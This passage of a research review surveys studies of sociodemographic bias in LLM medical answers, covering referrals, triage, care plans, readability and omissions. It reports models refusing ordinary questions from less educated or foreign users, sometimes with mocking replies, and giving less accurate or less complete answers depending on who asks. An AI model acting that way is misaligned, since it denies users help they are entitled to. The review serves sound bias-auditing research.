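*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tested whether LLMs' answers about digestive complaints changed with the patient's stated identity. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model write 100 clinic cases, which two senior gastroenterologists reviewed. Each case had one version without an identity label and 33 versions with a label. In June 2025 the researchers asked ten LLMs four questions about every version, which gave 136,000 answers. The questions were whether the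 patient had a functional bowel disorder (one without visible damage to the bowel) and whether the patient needed further tests, an endoscopy or a mental health referral.

The answers about mental health differed most between groups. These were the odds of a referral relative to the version without a label:

| Label | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black, unhoused | 1.63 | 1.33 to 1.99 |
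| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23 to 1.84 |
| Low income | 1.49 | 1.21 to 1.82 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21 to 1.81 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18 to 1.77 |

The odds were also higher for unhoused patients of every other race. An odds ratio of 1.63 would raise a referral rate of 10% to about 15%, or a rate of 50% to 62%. This effect is in the same direction as the six-to-sevenfold figure from the emergency cases, but far smaller.

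It is unclear whether these patients got worse advice. Psychological therapy is an accepted treatment for some functional bowel disorders, so some of the extra referrals could have helped. A referral would do most harm if it replaced an endoscopy, but the models answered each question separately, so the experiment could not show whether this would happen. The researchers also pooled the ten models without examining how they differed, so a hospital that uses one of them cannot tell whether the result applies to that model. The study is not a fully independent confirmation of the emergency experiment, because three of its five authors worked on both.

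### Nurses' ratings of care plans

Having clinicians grade the answers that a model gives to different patients comes closer to measuring quality. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with nursing care plans in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*. In their single scenario, a nurse fails to get a needle into a heart patient's vein, and the patient becomes upset and insults the nurse. The 96 patient profiles covered every combination of sex, four age groups, three income levels, two education levels, and urban or rural residence. In August 2025, GPT-4 wrote 100 plans for each profile, 9,600 in all. The model was already old by then, as OpenAI had first released it in March 2023.

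Two researchers read all the plans and recorded which of eight themes each one contained. Nearly every plan included emotional support and communication, whoever the patient was, but other themes depended on the profile. Plans for women were 10% less likely than plans for men to cover safety and risk management. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than plans for high-income patients to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Rural patients were 23% more likely than urban patients to get a plan that involved their family, and the oldest patients were 62% more likely than a younger comparison group. Some of these differences could be warranted, since an older patient may rely more on relatives.

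Two cardiology nurses, each with more than 15 years of experience, then graded 500 of the plans for safety, clinical applicability and completeness. The scale ran from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.47. The nurses agreed well, with weighted kappas of 0.76 to 0.81. After adjustment for the other characteristics, the main differences were:

- Completeness was 0.33 points higher for low-income than for middle-income patients, and 0.22 points higher for urban than for rural patients.
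- Applicability was 0.18 points higher for low-income than for middle-income patients, and 0.14 points higher for urban than for rural patients.
- Safety was 0.34 points higher for men than for women.

Low-income patients therefore got plans that experienced nurses considered more complete, even though those plans left out one of the themes more often, so counting topics was a poor guide to quality here. Bai and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that GPT-4 wrote shorter and more directive plans for disadvantaged patients, much as some doctors simplify their explanations for people they assume will not follow them, and that the nurses rated these plans higher because they were more focused.

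The ratings hardly support their further conclusion that plans for socially advantaged patients were less safe. Urban plans scored only 0.09 points lower on safety than rural plans, income made no significant difference to safety, and men's plans scored higher than women's. The lower safety score for women, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, is the clearest evidence in the study that one group got worse advice. But it may be specific to this scenario, and only testing other scenarios could show whether it is. The patient is angry, and GPT-4 may have written more careful plans for an angry man because it associates men with violence.

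### Cases with an expert diagnosis

A firmer test uses cases for which experts have already agreed on the answer. Early work of this kind tested GPT-4 in its first year. Zack and colleagues (2024, *The Lancet Digital Health*) found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups than for patients of European descent, according to a summary by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*). Zack and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write teaching cases, and it described male patients far too often, even for illnesses such as COVID-19 that are about as common in women.

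At about the same time, Ito and colleagues (*The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*) added the word "White" or "Black" to 45 vignettes with known answers and found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. The two results are compatible because GPT-4 could recommend different tests to different groups and still name the right disease equally often. Also, 45 vignettes are far too few to detect a gap of a few percentage points; detecting one took more than a thousand in the worked example.

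Omar, Sorin and colleagues reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and counted 22 that found bias. This count does not show how common bias is in medical AI, though many readers have taken it that way. The review included studies of recommendation letters, advice to students and Spanish adjectives, and the reviewers warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published. The count is also doubtful. They report racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11 studies, but their summary table describes two of those 11, including the one by Ito and colleagues, as finding no significant bias.

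*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extended Zack and colleagues' design to three Chinese models: Qwen-turbo from Alibaba, Ernie-lite-8k from Baidu, and Baichuan2-turbo. Their makers have since replaced all three with newer generations. The researchers used 19 cases from NEJM Healer, a teaching collection in which experts have ranked the likely diagnoses. They tested each case with all 32 combinations of the patient's sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education, income and health insurance, and ran every prompt 25 times on each model, for a total of 45,600 responses.

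They then looked at how each model ranked the experts' top diagnosis. In 11 of the 19 cases, at least one patient characteristic significantly affected that ranking. Sex had an effect in eight cases, ethnicity in seven, income in five, education in three and insurance in two. In total, 25 of 95 results were significant after correction for multiple testing, many more than chance would produce.

The shifts did not consistently favor any group, except that insured patients did better in the two cases where insurance mattered. A minority patient might get a better ranking than a Han patient with one illness and a worse ranking with another. This looks more like instability than discrimination against a group. Running each prompt 25 times accounts for randomness in the replies, but the researchers did not test harmless rewordings, which might have moved the rankings as much as the labels did.

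However, the three models more often referred patients to another hospital if they belonged to an ethnic minority, had a low income or lacked insurance, and more often recommended pain medication for men. The study had no expert answers to compare these recommendations with. Liu, Zheng and colleagues interpret the referrals as a possible refusal to treat, though a referral can also get a patient to a better-equipped hospital. In a separate test, the models rated statements about the patients in eight further cases. They rated patients as having healthier relationships with other people if the patients were Han, insured, better educated or better off, although the cases were otherwise identical.

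### Emergency records with known outcomes

A patient's later outcome is a stronger standard than an expert's opinion. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas used this standard in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers took real records from the emergency departments of Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. Three open-source models had to pick the patient more likely to deteriorate. Given only neutral clinical information, all three scored well above chance.

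The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. Such a switch is a mistake because the hospital's records show who needed care first. The team tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*).

Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused the most consistent harm. It made every model do worse on both hospitals' records. In the worst result for any model and hospital, it turned the choice away from the sicker patient in 9.4% of comparisons. The worst result for a history of psychiatric emergencies was 9.5%, and the models differed a great deal. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

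Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral with stigmatizing descriptions, and the stigmatizing ones had a larger harmful effect in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The examples that UT Southwestern gives differ in medical content as well as tone, although Alexander presents the two descriptions as different ways to phrase the same idea. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a patient in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes one at immediate risk of an overdose or infection. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of tone. Moving the second patient down the queue is still hard to defend, because that patient, if anything, needs closer attention.

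Another experiment from the same month seems to contradict the finding on race. In *Disparity Laundering*, Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang took 120 real encounters from Beth Israel and changed only the racial descriptor, for example from "47-year-old male" to "47-year-old Black male". They gave the cases to 20 teams of AI agents, built from five open models in four arrangements. The team treated the Black version as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, and the other three runs showed no difference, according to SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026).

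Both results can be true, because Jarrett and colleagues counted a shift as harmful when it moved priority away from a patient who later deteriorated. If the word "Black" makes a model rate a case as more urgent, adding it to the sicker patient's record pushes the model toward the right choice, which does not count as harm. Any harm would fall on the patients who wait longer as a result. The 57 runs also show the direction of the shift but not its size, which could be small. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that a test of a commercial product, ChatGPT Health, found no significant effect of race or gender on its triage advice.

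Comparing patients in pairs makes the outcome easy to score, but a triage nurse has to rank everyone in the waiting room. Both hospitals in Jarrett and colleagues' study are academic centers in the United States, and no patient's care depended on the models' choices.

### Labels that carry information about risk

A defender of the models can reply that some labels tell a doctor something useful. If a disease is more common in one group, the same symptoms make it more likely in a member of that group. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

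odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a hypothetical disease affects 2% of patients in one group and 4% in another, and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 10. A patient with the finding has a 17% chance of the disease if they are from the first group and a 29% chance if they are from the second. If doctors order a scan whenever the chance exceeds 20%, they would be justified in scanning only the patient from the second group, even though the clinical facts are identical.

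This reply is sound in principle, but it depends on facts that can be checked. The label has to predict the disease among patients who already have the same findings, and the model has to adjust in the right direction and by about the right amount. In the experiment by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, the adjustment for income goes in the wrong direction. Poverty generally goes with worse health, so a model that treated low income as a sign of risk would order more scans for poor patients, not fewer. A model might instead be adjusting for what the patient can afford, but that is not a medical reason to test less.

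The reply is stronger for the mental health referrals. Depression and anxiety are more common among sexual and gender minorities and among people without homes, which could justify asking about mood more often, but it would be hard to justify six or seven times as many assessments as the cases called for. It is less clear whether the reply holds for frequent emergency visits. Frequent visitors may on average be less likely to deteriorate during any one visit, in which case the label would improve a model's predictions overall. Jarrett and colleagues attached the label to patients who did deteriorate, so they measured how much harm it does when it is misleading, not whether it helps on balance.

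Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, directly asked seven models which of two 10-year-olds was more likely to become obese when the children differed in one respect, such as race, family income, or whether they lived in the city or the country. The models, all from late 2025 or early 2026, were newer than those in most of the other experiments: GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Thinking, Grok-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Qwen-3.5 Plus. The researchers entered 78 English prompts three times each on every model's public website, which gave 1,638 replies. The questions covered six areas, including diet, sleep and family history.

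The models made 42 decisions, one per model in each area, and named the low-income child in 40 of them. Most models also named Black and Hispanic children over White children in most areas. These answers match real differences in obesity rates. In the United States, Black and Hispanic children have higher rates than White children, and low income is among the most consistent predictors of childhood obesity.

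But the prompts specified that both children were healthy and that "all other conditions are equal". Much of the difference between groups comes from food, safe places to play and access to care. If those are equal too, most of the reason to expect a difference is gone, and "about the same" is the better answer. If "equal" refers only to the children's health, the population figures still apply. The prompt is ambiguous, so it is hard to call either answer wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* would class a question about obesity rates as descriptive, but here the model has to judge an individual child. Telling a parent that her daughter is at higher risk because the girl is Black gives the parent nothing to act on.

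The answers about urban and rural children are harder to justify by real differences in risk. Models from Western companies tended to name the rural child as being at higher risk, while models from Chinese companies tended to name the urban child. Which group is at higher risk does vary between countries, so each model may have answered for its home country, but the prompts named no country and a parent would not know which one the answer applied to. The researchers then gave both children the same risk factor, such as sleeping less than nine hours a night. A shared risk factor is little reason to change which child is at higher risk, but it changed the answer in 22 of 42 decisions about urban and rural children, compared with 8 of 42 about income.

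All seven models passed a check for stigmatizing language, but the researchers applied it only to replies about a child with no stated identity.

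## Experiments that test whether facts change with the person asking

Factual questions are a simpler test than clinical cases because the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. For example, ovulation usually happens around the middle of the menstrual cycle. Researchers keep the question the same, put a description of the asker in front of it, and count the correct answers.

### Biographies of the user

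Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They placed short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions. The four main biographies described a neuroscientist from Boston, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'", and a man from a Russian village with little schooling and limited English. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which newer versions have since replaced.

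On TruthfulQA, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers than they did when given no biography. The results on SciQ were weaker. Claude did clearly worse for less educated users, and Claude and Llama did worse for non-native speakers at a significance threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. GPT-4's small drops for less educated users were not significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for the user who had both little education and limited English.

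A follow-up experiment isolated the effect of education by using pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language. These were the percentages of correct answers on SciQ:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
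| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's results show that two traits can compound. Claude did as well for the educated Iranian as for the educated American, but less education lowered its score by 2.4 points for the American and by 25.5 points for the Iranian. If the effects of nationality and education had only added together, Claude would have answered about 92% of questions correctly for the less educated Iranian instead of 69%.

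The other two models did not show this pattern. GPT-4's scores barely moved. Llama lost about 12 points or more with every biography, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so the added text itself seems to have lowered its scores. The wording of a biography also matters. With a different biography of a less educated Iranian man, Claude's score fell by 16 points instead of 26.

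Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which do not count as correct. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% with no biography. It refused only 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners, so the refusals also depended on the combination of less education and foreign origin. The other two models refused less than 2% of questions from every group.

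Claude refused to discuss anatomy, women's health and drugs, among other topics, with some of these users. When a less educated foreign user asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question had nothing to do with the user's interest in fishing, cars and folk music. It answered the same question correctly for everyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users, including replies in imitation broken English.

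The researchers acknowledge that their biographies are exaggerated, since a language model wrote most of them and such models tend to produce caricatures. They also acknowledge that people don't normally introduce themselves this way before asking a question, but note that a chatbot with memory may have the same information. Neither set of questions is medical, although SciQ includes some human biology.

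Another problem is that the biographies of non-native speakers combine broken English with foreign origin. Wording can lower accuracy even without a biography. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of general-knowledge questions correctly in standard English, but 73.7% when the questions imitated the English of French speakers and 68.8% when they imitated that of Arabic speakers. Because this experiment reworded the questions, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues left unchanged, it cannot show how much of the gap they found comes from wording.

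### Biomedical questions and newer models

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test. They put one-line descriptions of the asker before questions from five collections, including 809 yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research from PubMedQA. They also instructed all six models to answer objectively.

When the description was unrelated to the question, as with an aspiring shipbroker, every model did significantly worse on PubMedQA. Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 40.2% to 18.1%. More advanced models lost less, with drops of 9.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.3 for Llama 4 Maverick and 3.3 for DeepSeek-R1. When the description fitted the question, five of the six models did better than with no description, three of them significantly. This pattern is bad for patients, since few people work in the field of their own illness.

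The results for education are mixed. The researchers tested three Claude models with askers at different reading levels. Claude 3 Sonnet got 31.0% of the biomedical questions right for the lowest level and 40.8% for the highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 51.1% and 52.2%, which is not a significant difference. In a separate comparison of authority, two of the three models answered askers such as high school students at least as accurately as senior experts, and the third was only slightly less accurate for them. Claude 3 Sonnet is from the same generation as Claude 3 Opus, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested, so a large drop in accuracy for askers who seem uneducated may have been particular to that generation.

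Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy depended more on the asker's attitude than on their education. It fell from 53.2% to 39.7% for askers who described themselves as skeptical, and to 41.4% for those who described themselves as easily convinced.

Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 answers from all five collections in which an unrelated description of the asker had changed whether the model was correct. In 868 of them the model replied that it lacked some knowledge, although it had answered the same question without a description. For example, one model answered a question about knee strength in Parkinson's disease when nobody was described, but told a retired Salvation Army volunteer that it lacked the expertise. In another 229 the model held back because of the asker's presumed intent. Much of the lost accuracy therefore comes from missing rather than false answers, and a patient who gets no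 answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

PubMedQA is a limited stand-in for patients' questions. Its questions are phrased for researchers, and even the best model got only about half of them right without a description.

Real users also reveal who they are more gradually, over a conversation. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and attached each one to the same 102 questions about whether the user should seek medical help for a symptom. A doctor had confirmed that the right answers did not depend on the user's demographics. The researchers measured how likely Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were to answer yes.

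For Llama 3, the likelihood differed significantly between Black and White users on a little under half of the medical questions. Chance alone would produce a significant difference on about one in twenty. Both models tended to advise most non-White groups to seek help more often than they advised White users to, and older users less often than younger ones. Qwen3 also advised non-binary users to seek help less often than men.

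These differences are consistent but small. The researchers' plots show average effects of up to about 0.1 in log odds for ethnicity and gender, which would move a 50% chance of a yes to 52.5%. They also chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where a shift is easiest to produce. People from different groups also talked about different topics, which may explain part of the effect. Kearney and colleagues measured the consistency of the answers, not their correctness, so their results cannot show which group got worse advice. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalized models can answer factual questions to fit a user's history instead of the truth.

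Tests of still newer models mostly describe the patient in a medical exam question, not the person asking, though in a chatbot conversation these are often the same person. Testoni and Calixto removed the answer options from some of their questions and had GPT-5.1 reply freely. Its accuracy was 69.3% on the original questions and fell by 3.8 points when a sentence described the patient as homosexual and by 0.6 points when the sentence said heterosexual. With answer options, the drops were only 1.4 and 0.8 points, so multiple-choice tests may understate the effect on the replies people get. In one case, the model correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis, but switched to a kidney disease caused by HIV when the patient was described as homosexual. Nothing in the case pointed to HIV, and the model remained highly confident.

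In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) separated a patient's identity from details of daily life. They edited 150 exam questions to add an identity (for example, a Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city), a detail of daily life (for example, symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque), or both. They made similar versions for Indigenous Canadian and Southeast Asian patients, and a clinician confirmed that none of the edits changed the right answer. As a control, they added a sentence about the patient arriving with a relative and showing identification.

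Either edit alone left GPT-5.2's accuracy within about half a point of the control, on average. Together, the edits lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points, or about six questions out of 150, and DeepSeek-R1's by 7.1 points. The combined version also changes more of the text than the control does, which could explain part of the drop.

Other recent results show smaller differences. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 showed no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy by race when it worked from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small differences among male patients, but neither was consistently less accurate for any one race. Newer models appear less sensitive to who the person is, but some cues still lower their accuracy by a few points, and no label has the same effect in every model.

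### Readability and tone

Several studies have compared the style of the answers instead of their accuracy. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, created 84 patient profiles by combining four age groups, three sexes (female, male and intersex) and seven ethnic groups. They generated 500 medical questions for each profile and had Llama 3 8B answer all 42,000. The questions differed across profiles, but the model that wrote them did not know which profile each was for.

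Replies to intersex people were longer and scored as harder to read, at a school grade level of 24.6, compared with 22.7 for women and 22.5 for men. Native American and Pacific Islander users got the least readable advice in every medical category, and White and Asian users got the most readable. The largest gaps roughly doubled when the researchers combined sex and ethnicity. They report no results by age.

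Grade levels above 20 are implausible for a chatbot's advice, and the formula helps to explain them:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The reported averages, combined with the paper's other readability score, imply sentences of about 41 words for men and 44 for intersex people. Chatbots rarely write such long sentences, but they often write lists without full stops, which software can count as one sentence. The scores may therefore partly reflect formatting. A reply that repeats "American Indian or Alaska Native" also contains more long words than one that repeats "White". Some extra content for intersex patients could be warranted, since their medical needs can differ.

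*The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Each model played a doctor telling a patient about a diagnosis such as obesity or pancreatic cancer, and the 156 prompts varied the patient's age, sex, education and region of origin. Both models used simpler language for people with less education. Claude wrote at about a seventh-grade level for patients with a high school education or less, and at a twelfth-grade level for those with a medical degree. Region and sex made little difference. On average, the replies were harder to read than health agencies recommend.

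The researchers also measured two kinds of empathy. Scores for showing that the doctor understands the patient's feelings were high for everyone. Scores for sharing those feelings were lower for patients with a medical degree than for those with a high school education. But the two LLM judges often disagreed about which replies were empathetic, and GPT-4o rated its own replies higher than Claude's. Human raters from the research team found GPT-4o's replies to African women less warm than its replies to European women. That comparison used few replies, and the difference did not appear in either LLM judge's scores.

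Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, found almost no differences by race or ethnicity. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B write discharge instructions from the records of 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV. They repeated this four times, changing only the recorded race or ethnicity. Readability, emotional tone and word choice did not differ significantly. How often GPT-4 named people, places and other specific things did differ across groups (p = 0.047), but no pair of groups differed significantly after correction.

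Sample size may explain part of the conflict with *Dr. Bias*. Kondrup and Imouza had 6,000 replies for each ethnic group, enough to detect very small differences, while Hanna and colleagues had 100 per model and warn that they could have missed subtle ones. Hanna and colleagues also used mostly larger models and did not include Indigenous or intersex patients, for whom Kondrup and Imouza found the largest gaps. The task may matter too. Omar, Sorin and colleagues describe another study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplified radiology reports to different reading levels depending on the patient's race.

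None of these measures can show whether the medical content differs. "Take no more than 4 grams a day" and "Take no more than 6 grams a day" get the same scores for readability and emotional tone, but the second is dangerous advice about paracetamol. A reply that leaves out the signs of an emergency can even get better style scores, because it is shorter and more cheerful. Only a check of the content can show whether a reply in simpler language for a less educated patient has left out a dose or a deadline. Yao and colleagues caution that readability is not the same as comprehension, and Kondrup and Imouza leave the accuracy of the advice to future work.

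### False claims that everyone receives

An answer can harm one group even when it is the same for every asker. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) tested whether chatbots repeat discredited claims about race. Between May and August 2023, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Some questions were based on false beliefs that Hoffman and colleagues had found among medical trainees. Two physicians checked the replies.

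Each of the four models repeated at least one false or outdated claim, and all four described differences in skin thickness between Black and White people that do not exist. GPT-4 correctly answered every time that pain threshold does not differ, while Claude sometimes described a false biological difference. All four answered that White people do not have larger brains.

The questions about organ function show why mentioning race does not always matter. The models brought race into their answers about calculating lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black patient. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes gave the withdrawn race-adjusted formula for kidney function even when the question did not mention race.

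A paired-prompt experiment would miss the kidney error. If a Black user and a White user both get the old formula, the experiment will measure no gap, although the error mainly harms Black patients. To find such errors, researchers have to check the answers against current medicine.

Omiye and colleagues looked for any harmful reply, so their results show which harmful replies the models could produce, but not how often users saw them. They ran each question only five times, so they could also have missed rarer errors.

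Later models did better but still made some errors. Pfohl and colleagues put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2. Its answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race contained no race-based claims, but other answers still had some of the problems that Omiye and colleagues had reported. In the 2024 test by Deb and Rodman, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still accepted some false statements about racial biology.

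For models from 2025 and 2026, the evidence is less direct. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models on four sets of medical questions. By default, the models added demographic details that were not in the question in only 0.7% of replies, and none of those replies relied on stereotypes. A prompt about diversity, equity and inclusion raised the share to 33.1%. Most of the additions were harmless, but in 2.4% of replies the model changed its answer, nearly always to a wrong one. These results suggest that newer models seldom add racial claims on their own, but they do not show how a model would answer a direct question about skin thickness or kidney function.

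Researchers can also test whether the false beliefs affect treatment. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on cases of patients in pain. They varied race and sex, either by stating them or by changing only the patient's name. In their larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole study. The few that remained significant after correcting within a single model favored Black patients.

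Young and Matthews provide good evidence against a racial gap in the models' pain ratings. On 50 cases written by clinicians, they could rule out differences of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. By comparison, Hoffman and colleagues found a gap of about half a point among trainees who held more false beliefs. The evidence on opioid recommendations is weaker, because Young and Matthews' smaller study, of four models and six cases, could not rule out a 20-percentage-point difference, which is larger than the treatment gap among those trainees. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, one model setup recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of replies and another in 93%.

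## Experiments on health literacy and what answers leave out

Xu and colleagues released *MIRA* in May 2026 to test whether models leave more out of their answers when people ask medical questions in plain words.

### How the test varies a question

Two medically trained members of the team wrote 60 low-risk questions from medical guidelines, on topics such as pregnancy, mental health, infectious disease and cancer screening. They excluded emergencies, suicide and psychosis. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each question in eight versions, one for every combination of language (English or Chinese), register (formal or colloquial) and health-literacy signal (high or low).

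One question is about a rule for animal bites, under which a patient can stop the course of rabies vaccine if the dog or cat is still healthy after ten days. Two of its versions are both formal English and differ only in the health-literacy signal:

- The technical version asks for the "applicable prerequisite criteria" for using ten-day observation in "post-exposure rabies prophylaxis".
- The plain version asks what has to be true for "the ten-day watch period to be used after possible rabies exposure".

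Xu and colleagues put each version into three formats: a direct question, a question after a polite greeting, and a question after a sentence of context. They combined each format with three framings: a neutral one, one that cited an authority such as the American Diabetes Association, and one in which the user acknowledged that the model is not a doctor. They sent the resulting 4,320 prompts (60 × 8 × 3 × 3) to each of five models and collected 21,600 answers.

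The main measure, called underinformative simplification, is in effect an omission score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An answer gets a 2 if it softens a detail or two but keeps the core information. It gets a 3 if vague language leaves the reader unable to judge the situation without help. An LLM judge gave these scores, along with separate ones for completeness, actionability, refusals and disclaimers.

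### What plain wording changed

The models answered every question and rarely added disclaimers. The two medically trained authors checked 230 answers, about 1% of the total, and found no factual errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.3%.

Plain wording raised the omission score by 0.117 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.14. Completeness worsened by 0.099 points and actionability by 0.078. The omission score rose in all five models:

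| Model | Average omission score | Increase with plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.16 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.25 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.30 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.32 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | 0.10 |

The effect of wording is small, about 3% of the distance from the best score to the worst. The choice of model matters much more. The difference between DeepSeek and Llama is 0.79 points, almost seven times as large.

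A small average can hide a few large losses, so Xu and colleagues also compared matched pairs of answers, 2,160 for each model. Depending on the model, the answer to the plain version scored at least one point worse in 17 to 26% of pairs and at least two points worse in 1 to 3%. Some answers also improved. GPT-5.4 did worse with plain wording in about 563 pairs, which alone would have raised its average by more than the observed 0.16. The improvements must therefore add up to at least 275 points. If each was one point, about one pair in eight improved, roughly half as many as got worse.

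Two of GPT-5.4's pairs, both from questions in Chinese, illustrate the losses. The answer to a technically worded question about caffeine in pregnancy included the fact that a fetus clears caffeine slowly because it has little of the enzyme that breaks it down. The answer to the plainly worded version left this out, and the score went from 1 to 2. The other pair was about choosing foods with a low glycemic index (GI), a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar. The answer to the technical version included the cut-off, a GI of 55 or less, and the reason it matters for blood sugar after a meal. The answer to the plain version included neither, and the score went from 1 to 3. The caffeine omission would hardly change what a pregnant woman does, but a reader who doesn't know the cut-off cannot use a GI figure to choose foods.

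Xu and colleagues write that the average effect does not by itself establish clinical significance. They describe the gap as a difference in information, not evidence of harm, and note that nobody has determined how much a reply can omit before a patient cannot make a sound decision.

### How reliable the result is

The experiment also tested a second kind of rewording, changing the register from formal to colloquial, which altered the omission score by only 0.003 points. New wording alone therefore does not seem to make answers leave out more, so Yang and colleagues' objection that models change their answers after almost any edit is weaker for this experiment.

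When users asking in English cited an authority, the omission score rose by 0.116 points, about as much as with plain wording. Someone who cites a guideline is unlikely to seem uninformed, so a model's assumptions about the user's expertise may not fully explain the omissions. Acknowledging that the model is not a doctor also made the English answers slightly worse.

The answers were scored by GPT-5.4-mini, which belongs to the same family as GPT-5.4, one of the models being tested. On the 230 answers that people also scored, its omission score matched the human score in 82% of cases and was never more than one point away. Its scores were slightly more lenient than the human scores, by an average of 0.04 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.17 for the other models. These differences show no sign of bias toward its own family, though only 27 of the 230 answers came from GPT-5.4.

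The judge's leniency of 0.17 points is larger than the effect of wording, but it cancels out if it is the same for both versions of a question. The judge could be stricter with the plain version, since a plain question may draw a plainer answer, and a judge can mark plain answers down as vague even when instructed not to. Xu and colleagues checked the judge's agreement with people separately by model family, but not by the wording of the question.

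They also collected 300 real posts from people seeking medical help, half in English from Reddit and half in Chinese from the social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote). They ranked the ten combinations of model and language by how much the answers left out. The ranking for the real posts resembled the one for the test questions, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.87. This suggests that models that omit more in the test also omit more in ordinary use, though the evidence is only ten data points from five models. Because the analysis compared models rather than writers, it does not show that real people who write plainly get less information.

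### Simpler wording and less content

There are good reasons for a model to use simpler words. About 40% of adults in the UK struggle with health information, according to Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*. The dispute is over what else changes when the words do. These invented sentences give the GI advice in three ways:

| Version | Advice |
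|---|---|
| Technical and complete | Select foods with a glycemic index of 55 or below to limit postprandial glucose excursions. |
| Plain and complete | Choose foods with a GI of 55 or less. They raise your blood sugar more slowly after you eat. |
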